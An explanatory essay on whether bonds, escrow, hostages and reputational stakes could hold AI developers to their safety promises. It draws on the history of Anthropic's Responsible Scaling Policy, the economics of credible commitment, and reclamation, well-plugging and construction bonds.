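# Bonds, hostages and reputational stakes as commitment devices for AI developers

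## Why would an AI developer put money behind a safety promise?

A commitment device is an arrangement someone makes now so that changing their mind later is impossible or carries a penalty. A builder who posts a bond before starting work loses the money if they abandon the job. AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, but they can rewrite many of them themselves. Whether a bond, an escrow account, an insurance policy or their reputation could hold them to their word depends first on what they promised and how those promises have changed.

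Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These three have each published a safety framework, a policy on how the company will test for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic keeps every version of its policy online, so anyone can trace a promise from its first wording to its latest.

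### The 2023 promise

Anthropic built the policy on if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must delay training or release until certain safeguards are in place. In a later review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that this form suited risks that did not yet exist but might arrive quickly. For example, a model good enough at biology to help someone build a weapon would require stronger barriers against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

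In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The models of 2023 were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to self-replicate. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic promised to test for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware. It aimed to set the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold safety margin. If a model triggered a test and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would stop training.

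Anthropic stated in bold type that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to comply with its policy. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

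Anthropic could get out of the policy's restrictions in two ways. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, provided that the company published the change before acting on it. The company could also imagine loosening the restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but it said it would do so only in consultation with governments. Competition from ordinary commercial rivals did not qualify. According to a footnote, the fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

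### How the exception for competitors grew

Thirteen months later, Anthropic widened the exception, which had covered a rogue state on the brink of causing a catastrophe. A footnote in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) extended it to any other developer that passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. If that posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including its own share, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

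METR, the non-profit evaluation group that helped to develop this kind of policy, had recommended a similar clause in 2023, before the footnote was written, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Under METR's version, a developer that went ahead because others were doing so had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original concept and later led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic.

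### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaced the earlier policy on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the general promise to pause. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Protecting model weights against hackers working for well-resourced states, for instance, is now a recommendation for the industry, while the ASL-3 protections already in place remain a commitment.

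In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can show they have contained the risk, and the delay lasts until Anthropic's own safeguards match theirs. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

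In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months with its own assessment of how dangerous its models are. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public but not "hard commitments". It has met some of those goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target. The company also uses this archive to record any goals it has "meaningfully modified".

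Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is a collective action problem, since the danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also said in its announcement that its test results were ambiguous. Models could pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It added that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that a single company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards for later levels. The announcement cites the research organisation RAND, which judged its own highest standard for securing model weights "currently not possible" without help from the national security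 community.

Karnofsky goes further than the company. He thinks unilateral pause commitments were never a good idea, because some firms not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also argues that the old rules pressured staff to conclude that thresholds had not been crossed. He does accept that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus had his crew do to him before they sailed past the Sirens, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

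The critics' complaint is that people relied on Anthropic's promise to pause; few of them wanted it to pause simply because it had said it would. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thanks the company for announcing the change in advance but concludes that it "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon". He quotes an exchange in which an Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, told a doubter that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and pointed to the sentence in bold. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but he wants the company held to account for having made the promise. Williams and Freund are milder. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely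 to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment the company would not keep.

On the wording alone, Anthropic has the stronger case. The policy allowed amendments from the first day, and the exception for competitors had been public for sixteen months. But the 2023 text contained no such exception, and the company and its staff cited the bold sentence when others asked what the policy meant.

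### A promise its author can rewrite

The dispute matters beyond one company because any developer could face the same problem with timing. Anthropic gave up very little by promising to pause in September 2023, since its tests put its best model, Claude 2, below ASL-3. The benefits came early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He means this as evidence that good conduct is rewarded, but it also means that a developer can collect part of the reward for a promise years before it has to keep it.

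Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. According to Karnofsky, the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the later thresholds within two years, but he saw no plausible way to have the matching safeguards ready in that time without pausing, "potentially for years", or doing something equally drastic. By then the company had far more to lose from a pause than it had in 2023, and its own board could still rewrite the promise.

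The company also judges whether the conditions that trigger its promise have been met. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's first threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026), in its running log of changes to the policy, adds that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. Nothing in this record suggests that the finding was dishonest, but no outsider could overrule it.

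A developer can slow down without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a six-week delay to Anthropic's next frontier model and said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose on the news, Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). This is good evidence that a short pause need not be ruinous, but weak evidence about promises. Amodei presented the company's new measures as voluntary steps that it hopes "to formalize over time", and the company itself judges whether it has made enough progress to end the delay.

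### Breaking a promise and revising it

A developer breaches its framework when it fails to do what the version in force requires, and revises it when it changes those requirements through the framework's own procedure. Both can leave the public with less protection than promised, but a penalty written for breaches will not apply to revisions.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed several places where it had not followed the policy to the letter. In one case, it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The breach was trivial, and the company responded by extending the interval to six months.

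In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote on which would-be thieves of model weights those safeguards had to stop. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the amendment widened the exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general. Karnofsky writes that people had disagreed about what the standard meant, and that some had believed it covered technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. If that stricter reading was right, the amendment turned a likely breach into compliance, and if not, it cleared up a confusion.

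Anthropic removed the pause in February 2026 by revising its policy, and this was by far the largest change it had made. Suppose that in 2023 it had put up money that it would forfeit if it failed to follow the policy in force. It would have forfeited the money in 2024 for running tests three days late, but it would have owed nothing for removing the pause, because revising the policy didn't violate it.

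Tying the money to the original text would penalize the revision, but it would also penalize changes that nobody should want to punish. Among the shortfalls Anthropic listed in 2024, it had replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy with tests it considered stronger, without first amending the document. Some revisions also strengthen the policy. By July 2026 the company had reached version 3.4, its fourth update since February, and one of the four gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. But outsiders now get less notice of changes. The 2023 and 2024 versions required Anthropic to publish a change before it took effect, whereas since version 3.0 it may publish a change on the day it takes effect.

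### What a developer could put at stake

A bond is money or a guarantee that a company posts in advance and loses if it does not meet a stated obligation. In escrow, a neutral third party holds assets, such as cash or shares, and releases them on conditions agreed beforehand. An insurer can make cover conditional on a developer following its own safety policy, so a developer that ignores the policy risks having to pay for an accident itself. Reputation works without a contract, because a company loses customers, staff, investors and political goodwill when people stop believing it.

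No AI developer is known to have put up money or assets that it would lose if it broke its safety framework. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists measures meant to keep the company to the policy, including a responsible officer, channels for staff to report violations, protection for those who do, and a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. None of these would make Anthropic lose money if it broke the policy. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, but Anthropic addresses those rules in separate documents and still describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as "voluntary".

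That leaves reputation. Williams and Freund argue that the old pause commitment raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, which would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and that admitting to high risk in a Risk Report will not provoke the same reaction. Karnofsky is content with a milder sanction. He expects that if the company misses its new goals, it will be embarrassed, its leaders will be annoyed and performance reviews will reflect the failure. He concedes that this is a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training new models.

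## How does having something to lose make a promise credible?

A promise is hard to believe when the person making it will clearly want to break it later. Since the 1950s, economists have studied how commitment devices can make such a promise believable. They and other social scientists developed the theory for house sales, factory orders and threats of war, and much of it applies to an AI developer's promise to pause.

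### Why fewer options can be an advantage

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the American economist Thomas Schelling imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer can say that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller knows it isn't. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and he shows the seller the contract. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by having made higher prices worse for himself.

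The seller can get around the bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it and threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the small sum is worth taking. Any bond could have this weakness, because whoever is due to receive the forfeit can agree to waive it. Schelling suggests betting with so many people that buying them all out would cost too much, or using firms whose business depends on never renegotiating. Anthropic's 2023 promise was easier to escape than the bet because the company's own board could change it.

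Unlike the house buyer, who binds himself at the seller's expense, someone who makes a promise binds himself so that the other side will deal with him at all. Schelling observes that companies have a "right" to be sued, without which nobody would lend to them or sign a contract with them. His most extreme case is a kidnapper who wants to let his prisoner go but fears that the prisoner will talk to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but he can make the promise believable only by confessing to something that would expose him to blackmail, or by committing such an act in front of the kidnapper. His secret then serves as a hostage. Schelling notes that people in an earlier age exchanged human hostages, but in economics the term means any asset placed at risk to support a promise.

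Reputation can also make a promise credible, and Schelling thinks it is sometimes the only thing a person has to pledge. But the pledge is worthless unless outsiders can see both the promise and what the promiser does afterwards. Vague wording also weakens it, because a promiser who wants to back out can reinterpret the promise so that backing out seems consistent with it.

He also recommends breaking a large promise into small ones. If two people each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross provided the other does, whoever gives first may be cheated. If they give in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and each has a reason to keep going.

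### Hostages in business

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Oliver Williamson (1985) used hostages to model ordinary trade, reworking his 1983 article. He distinguished credible threats, which people make against rivals, from credible commitments, which support an exchange that both sides want. He thought economists had neglected credible commitments because they assumed courts would enforce any promise cheaply and well.

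In his model, a supplier has to buy specialised equipment before it can fill an order, and the customer may cancel. Suppose the equipment costs $12 and has no other use, and making the product costs another $20. The product will turn out to be worth between $0 and $100 to the customer, with every value equally likely. If cancelling is free, the supplier must charge $40 to break even, and the customer cancels whenever the product is worth less than $40. Many of those cancellations are wasteful, because once the supplier has bought the equipment, the product is worth making whenever its value exceeds $20.

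If the customer posts a $12 deposit that the supplier keeps upon cancellation, the supplier can break even at a price of $32. The customer cancels only when the product is worth less than $20, since paying $32 is then worse than losing the $12. Even after counting forfeited deposits, the customer's average gain rises from $18 to $20 per order. The lower price therefore gives the customer a reason to offer this hostage voluntarily.

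An AI developer has no supplier to reward it in this way. A safety promise mostly benefits the public, which does not negotiate a price. The reward for posting a bond would have to come from customers or recruits who prefer companies that post one, or from a government that offers those companies easier terms.

A hostage can be something other than money, and the promiser can keep hold of it. Williamson cites the economist Benjamin Klein on franchise chains that make franchisees rent their premises from the chain on short leases. A franchisee that lets quality slip can lose the lease, along with any money it spent on the site and can't recover.

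In the simple version of the model, cash is the ideal hostage because it fully compensates the supplier for wasted equipment. But a holder who wants the hostage for its own sake is tempted to seize it, perhaps by provoking a breach or exploiting a technicality. Williamson illustrates this with a king who loves his two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage. He should send the ugly one, since he would miss her just as much and the holder would be less inclined to keep her.

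According to Williamson, a hostage that the giver treasures and the holder does not want works well when its only purpose is to show that the giver can be trusted. Such a hostage is not always best, because a holder who would suffer from a breach also wants compensation. Experiments on hostages, including one in Werner Raub and Gideon Keren's *Hostages as a commitment device* (1993), suggest that compensation strongly affects whether people trust each other. A safety bond therefore involves a trade-off, since paying the money to those who hold it or judge the breach would compensate them but also give them a reason to find breaches.

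Both sides can also put something at risk. Williamson's main example is two rival oil companies that supply each other with petroleum products in regions where the recipient has no refinery. Each could cut the other off, so neither can cheat without risking retaliation. Mutual hostages would partly address Anthropic's complaint that a developer that pauses alone falls behind, because its rivals would also lose something by carrying on.

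### A trust game with numbers

*Commitments by Hostage Posting*, by the sociologist Werner Raub (2009), explains how hostages work in a trust game. One player decides whether to trust the other, who then decides whether to honour that trust. Suppose a government must either rely on a developer's promise to pause at a danger threshold or impose strict rules. The invented numbers below measure how much better or worse off each side is than it would be under the strict rules.

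| What happens | Government | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Government imposes strict rules | 0 | 0 |
| Government relies on the promise, developer keeps it | 10 | 10 |
| Government relies on the promise, developer breaks it | −20 | 25 |
| The same, but the developer forfeits a bond of 20 | −20 | 5 |

Without a bond, a developer that cares only about its own payoff will break the promise, because it gets 25 from breaking it and only 10 from keeping it. The government can work this out, so it imposes the rules. Both sides then get nothing, although both would have preferred that the developer make the promise and keep it.

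With a bond of 20 at stake, the developer gets 5 if it breaks the promise and still gets 10 if it keeps it. The government can work this out, so it relies on the promise. The developer never loses the bond and ends up with 10 instead of nothing, so it is willing to post the bond without being told to. The government gets none of the money in this table, so the bond works only by changing what the developer will want to do later.

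Under Raub's condition, the hostage must be worth more to the promiser than the temptation to cheat, which here is 25 minus 10, or 15. A bond of 14 would fail because the developer could break the promise, lose the bond and still have 11.

### The condition for keeping a promise

The game assumes that a developer which breaks its promise always loses the bond and loses nothing else. In practice nobody may notice the breach, or an adjudicator may excuse it, and a breach that becomes public can cost the developer customers and staff whether or not anyone collects the bond. If we allow for both, a self-interested developer keeps its promise when

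pF + R ≥ G

G, the breach gain, is what the developer gains by breaking or weakening the promise instead of keeping it. F is the forfeit, and p, the enforcement probability, is the chance that someone detects the breach, an adjudicator judges it to be one, and the developer then loses the forfeit. R is the reputational loss the developer expects, much of it future profit. R is not multiplied by p because customers and employees can leave without waiting for a ruling, but it is smaller if the breach is likely to stay secret.

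In the game, the developer's gain from breaking its promise, G, is 15. If it has an even chance of losing its bond and expects a reputational loss of 5, the bond must be at least 20, because half of 20, plus 5, is 15. If the chance of enforcement falls to one in ten, the bond must be at least 100. A bond that is unlikely to be enforced therefore has to be many times larger than the gain from breaking the promise.

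These quantities matter when the developer is tempted to break its promise, which may be years after making it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that if such AI brought enormous economic growth, sums that look very large today might then look trivial. Similarly, if F is a fixed sum of money and G grows with the company, a bond that was big enough when the developer posted it can become too small.

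Making the bond enormous would not solve the problem, because a developer can lose its bond without cheating. An accident might look like negligence, or an adjudicator might misread an ambiguous test. In a fuller version of his model, Raub lets the promiser lose the hostage through bad luck and finds that the hostage can then have too much value as well as too little.

Suppose a developer that breaks its promise always loses the bond, one that keeps its promise still has a one in ten chance of losing it, and reputation plays no part. Breaking the promise then raises the chance of losing the bond by nine-tenths, so the bond must be at least about 17 to outweigh a temptation of 15. It can't exceed 100, because at that size the expected loss from a mistaken forfeit equals the 10 that the developer gains from being trusted. If the chance of a mistaken forfeit were one in two, the bond would have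 to be at least 30 to deter cheating and at most 20 for the developer to accept it, so no bond of any size would work, though more accurate judgments would help.

### Binding and signalling

A bond can bind the developer, signal its intentions, or both. It binds when it changes the developer's incentives so that keeping the promise is in its interest. It signals when the developer's willingness to post it shows others whether the developer means to keep its word, which they could not otherwise see.

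Three hypothetical developers make the same promise. The sincere one would keep it even without a bond. The tempted one, the developer from the trust game, would rather cheat but could tolerate a pause. The insincere one could not tolerate a pause, perhaps because it would run out of money, and intends from the start to break the promise. We assume that the government trusts any developer that posts a bond, that a developer without a bond gets a payoff of zero, and that every breach leads to forfeiture. The table shows payoffs before any forfeiture.

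| Developer | Payoff if it keeps the promise | Payoff if it breaks the promise | Bond of 10 | Bond of 20 | Bond of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 10 | 5 | Posts and keeps | Posts and keeps | Posts and keeps |
| Tempted | 10 | 25 | Posts and breaks | Posts and keeps | Posts and keeps |
| Insincere | −5 | 25 | Posts and breaks | Posts and breaks | Does not post |

A bond of 10 achieves nothing. A bond of 20 keeps the tempted developer to its promise, but the insincere one posts it too, because it can cheat, lose the 20 and still come out 5 ahead. A government that sees a bond of 20 therefore can't tell which kind of developer it is dealing with. Above 25, the insincere developer would lose by posting the bond, so it doesn't, and the government can tell it apart from the other two. No bond in the table separates the sincere developer from the tempted one, but this matters little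 to the government because a large enough bond makes them behave alike.

Mistaken forfeits can also prevent a bond from showing which developer is sincere. If the sincere developer has a 50% chance of losing its bond by mistake, it will post no more than 20, an amount the insincere developer would also be willing to post.

In Raub's own account, posting a hostage separates sincere promisers from insincere ones because the insincere give up more by posting it, even if they never lose it. He gives the example of an employee who moves house to be near a new job. Someone who hopes for an offer from another employer loses more by moving, because it weakens their position in negotiating with that employer, so those who do move are more likely to stay. Escrow might sort AI developers in a similar way if a company planning to race ahead needed the cash more than a cautious one did. But a sincere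 company that is short of money needs its cash too, so a bond may sort developers by wealth as much as by intention.

For a promise that falls due years later, binding the developer matters more than signalling its intentions. A signal shows what the developer intends at the time, and intentions change. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem and attribute it to new people taking over the decisions and to existing leaders changing their aims. Anthropic's leaders may have meant their promise to pause when they made it in 2023. A bond could have accurately signalled their sincerity then, but by 2026 it could have held the company to the promise only if losing the bond would still have been worse for it than pausing.

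### Four kinds of costly signal

Scholars of international relations have studied the same problem in threats and promises between states. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. It can sink costs, by spending money it will never get back, or tie its hands, by arranging to lose something later if it backs down. Kai Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that there are two more, instalment costs and reducible costs. He classifies the four by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender then does.

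Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The report is mainly about how governments can avoid misreading each other, but one of its three case studies covers how companies develop and release large language models.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
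| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | Public commitments to test models; policy statements |
| Sunk costs | Now | None, the money is gone | Large investments in testing facilities; licensing and registration requirements |
| Instalment costs | Later | None, the payments fall due anyway | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender recovers some or all of the cost | More interpretable models; work on common standards |

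CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender loses something if it fails to keep its word. Strictly, that definition covers only tied hands and reducible costs. Sunk and instalment costs are the same whether a developer keeps its promise or breaks it, so they add nothing to F. For example, a developer that builds an expensive testing laboratory has spent the same amount whether it acts on the results or ignores them. The laboratory may still be useful, for instance by making a breach easier to detect, which would raise p.

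Sunk and instalment costs can therefore work only as signals, and Patell and Guest doubt that these costs would do even that in the case they study. A state that secretly plans to exploit its advantage gains more from being believed than an honest state does, so it will pay at least as much to look honest. In the example of the three developers, being trusted is worth 10 to the sincere developer, which will keep its promise, and 25 to the insincere one, which will break it. The insincere developer will therefore pay any fee that the sincere one would. A forfeit avoids this problem because only a developer that breaks its promise has to pay it.

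A developer's existing public promises tie its hands only as far as people punish it for breaking them, so their force depends on the reputational loss R. A contract to pay a penalty after a breach would tie its hands with money. Cash in escrow is a reducible cost, since the developer hands it over at the start and gets it back by keeping its word. Breaking the promise costs the developer F in either case, so in theory a penalty and an escrow of that size give the same incentive.

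Observers may not find all types of costly signal equally convincing. Quek told 1,707 American adults about an imaginary country that threatened war over territory, and asked how likely it was to carry out the threat. He varied the type of signal and its cost, which was zero, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs, a signal with a cost of 2 was no more credible than a free one. For reducible costs, which the country recovered in full if it carried out its threat, much like a refundable deposit, the average rating out of 6 rose from 3.11 at zero cost to 4.04 at a cost of 2 and 4.95 at a cost of 10. The experiment measured what members of the public believe about a threat between states, so it is only weak evidence of how regulators or customers would react to a developer's bond.

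Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals. They propose that the United States place assets in escrow, though they doubt that the sum could be large enough to outweigh the gains from breaking its promise. For a company, escrow has a practical advantage over a penalty due later, because a developer that has already handed over the money cannot spend it before a breach is discovered or refuse to pay afterwards.

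## What have bonds achieved in mining, oil, construction and nuclear power?

For decades, governments have taken money, or a guarantee of it, from companies that might later fail to meet an expensive obligation. A coal company earns its revenue while it digs and pays to restore the land once the coal is gone, when it gains most from breaking its promise and may have little left to lose. Oil companies face the same temptation when a well runs dry, as do the owners of a nuclear reactor when it shuts down. A builder who has underpriced a job may want to abandon it halfway.

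### Coal mines

In the United States, a company must post a bond for reclamation before it can open a coal mine. Reclamation generally means restoring the land's original contours and replanting it. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a review by the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, explains how regulators set the amount. The company submits a plan for the mine and its reclamation. The regulator, usually a state agency, estimates what the reclamation would cost if the company didn't do it, and the company must post enough to cover that. Regulators review the figure every few years. In 2017 Wyoming cut one mine's bond by almost $35 million because fuel had become cheaper and the mine could share equipment with a neighbour.

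Most companies pay a surety, a firm that guarantees the obligation. If the company does not reclaim the land, the surety pays the regulator or does the work. Sureties backed 76% of the $10.2 billion in coal bonds that regulators held in 2017. Collateral, such as cash or real estate, backed another 12%. The remaining 12% were self-bonds, in which a company with healthy finances simply promises to pay.

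Inspectors must visit each active mine about once a month and inspect it completely every quarter. At a mine in Tennessee, they found the company had left a slope too steep, and the federal regulator required another $272,000. Regulators release a bond in stages, starting with up to 60% once the company has filled and regraded the land. They keep the last part until the new vegetation has lasted five years, or ten in dry areas. West Virginia requires at least 500 woody plants per acre on land that is to become forest, which an inspector can check by counting.

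Companies forfeited more than 450 of these bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the required reclamation in 52% of cases and fell short in 22%. Regulators had not yet determined whether it was enough in the other 26%, partly because reclaiming a site can take many years. Among the cases with a known outcome, about 70% of the bonds were large enough.

Some bonds fell short because the company had not mined according to its plan, and others because the mine caused water pollution that the bond had not accounted for. Regulators may not approve a mine that they expect to cause long-term water pollution, so they leave the cost of treating it out of the original bond. The pollution may still appear late in the mine's life, when the company can no longer afford to add to the bond. A safety bond for AI could fall short for the same reason if the regulator assumed, when setting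 its size, that a model that passed its tests was safe.

### Self-bonds and the coal bankruptcies

To qualify for self-bonding, a coal company needed a record of solvency and had to pass one of three financial tests, such as having a net worth of at least $10 million. Its self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States. When federal regulators approved these rules in 1983, they noted that some companies were so financially sound that bankruptcy was unlikely.

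Between August 2015 and April 2016, the three largest American coal companies, Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, filed for bankruptcy. GAO puts their self-bonds at about $2 billion. *Now is the time to end self bonding*, a report by the western campaign group WORC, puts them at $2.3 billion.

In 2015 Wyoming decided that Alpha no longer qualified for self-bonding and ordered it to replace its $411 million self-bond with a more secure guarantee, but Alpha went bankrupt without doing so. The state could have stopped the company from mining, but that would have cut off the revenue that might pay for reclamation. Instead, it let Alpha keep mining without a valid bond and agreed not to enforce its order for the time being. In return, the state got a claim to $61 million, about 15% of the self-bond, that would rank ahead of other creditors' claims if the company was liquidated.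 Alpha replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order, as part of its bankruptcy settlement.

By late 2017 all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. The public avoided the bill because the companies survived, but the self-bonds had given Wyoming almost no power over Alpha. A self-bond loses its value when the company runs out of money, which is also when the company is most likely to abandon its mines. An AI developer that backed a safety promise only with its own general finances would have the same problem, because F would shrink as the company's troubles grew.

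In August 2016, the federal regulator advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds. There were $3.6 billion of them at the time, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Vows Changes to Mine Cleanup Program* (2016). The Interior Department withdrew the advice in 2017. GAO suggested that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds for coal mines, as the Bureau of Land Management had done in 2001 for hardrock mines, which produce metals such as gold and copper.

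### Oil and gas wells

When an oil well stops producing, the company has to plug it with cement and clean up the site. An open well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging and cleanup cost $35,000 to $200,000 a well, with an average of $71,000, according to *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026), a fact sheet from Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors public spending. The 2025 edition cites a 2019 GAO calculation that the average bond on federal land was $2,122 a well. That is about 3% of the average cost, so a company that abandoned a typical well would lose its bond but still save almost $69,000.

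The bonds were so small because the government had not raised the legal minimums since 1951 and 1960, even for inflation, and because one bond could cover any number of wells. By 2024 the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells at $671 per well, according to Bureau of Land Management figures cited by Taxpayers for Common Sense. The bureau, which runs oil and gas leasing on federal land, raised the minimums sharply that year but now proposes to restore the old ones.

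| Bond covers | Minimum before 2024 | Minimum under the 2024 rule | Proposal of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | $10,000 | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| All of a company's leases in one state | $25,000 | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| All of a company's leases nationwide | $150,000 | Abolished | Under consideration, at $150,000 |

The Bureau of Land Management argues in its proposed rule, *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), that high minimum bonds tie up capital and that many small companies can't get larger bonds at a reasonable price, because sureties demand heavy collateral and high premiums. It concedes that lower minimums could weaken the incentive to clean up, but it relies on its power to raise individual bonds, which its staff are supposed to review at least every five years. Bolster (2026) reports in *Error in a Recent BLM Lease Sale Has Wyoming Residents Concerned* that ranchers in Wyoming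 are unconvinced.

The bureau has not yet issued a final rule, but the higher minimums have never fully applied. Companies originally had until June 2026 to raise their statewide bonds to $500,000, and the bureau has since given them another year (*BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*).

The Interior Department has proposed a similar reversal for offshore platforms. Its 2024 rule required companies to provide nearly $7 billion in new guarantees for dismantling them, according to World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas industry to foot $6.9 billion decommissioning costs*. In March 2026 the department proposed to lower the credit rating a company needs to be exempt, reduce the cost estimates and give more weight to the financial strength of a site's previous owners. The law firm Bracewell (2026) expects that these changes could significantly cut companies' bonding obligations.

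A government that holds a bond can agree to reduce it, like the third party to Schelling's bet, and may do so if it comes to care more about production than clean-up. If an AI developer posted a bond with a government, the government's priorities could change in the same way, or the developer could lobby for that change.

State bonds for oil and gas wells have not done much better. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with plugging costs in 13 states and found that in 11 of them the required bond would not cover plugging an average orphaned well, one with no solvent owner. In Texas, companies that bond wells individually post $2 per foot of depth, while the state put the average plugging cost at about $16 per foot in 2024, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*.

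A company can also escape the duty to plug a well by selling it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are sold often and tend to go to low-revenue firms. Sold wells produce about as much as similar unsold ones, but their owners are less likely to plug them. A bond for an AI developer would therefore have to keep covering the model if the developer sold it or moved it to a subsidiary.

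### How a surety screens builders

Construction bonds depend more on who is willing to guarantee the forfeit than on its size. Since the Miller Act of 1935, the US government has required performance bonds on all but its smaller building projects, and many states and private owners require them too. The contractor pays a surety a premium, often 1% to 3% of the contract price, to guarantee that the contractor will finish the job. The bond usually covers the full contract price. The surety's obligation ends when the contractor completes the work to the agreed specification.

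If the contractor fails, the project owner declares a default and the surety investigates. The surety can lend the contractor money to finish, hire a replacement or pay the project owner's extra costs up to the limit of the bond. It then seeks repayment from the contractor. Before issuing the bond, the surety usually requires the contractor to sign an agreement to repay it. Often the contractor's shareholders must sign too, and they may have to pledge their own savings and homes.

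A surety works more like a lender than an insurer, because it aims to guarantee only contractors it expects not to fail. It studies a contractor's accounts, past projects, equipment and current workload, and may refuse to guarantee a job that looks too large. A contractor that no surety will back can't bid for work that requires a bond. Much of the benefit to the public comes from these refusals, which happen before anyone has broken a promise.

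Sureties sort companies more by competence and solvency than by honesty, although they also ask whether a contractor has kept its word in the past. They can judge contractors this way because builders finish or abandon thousands of projects every year, which leaves a record. No surety has comparable records of AI developers reaching a danger threshold and having to choose whether to pause.

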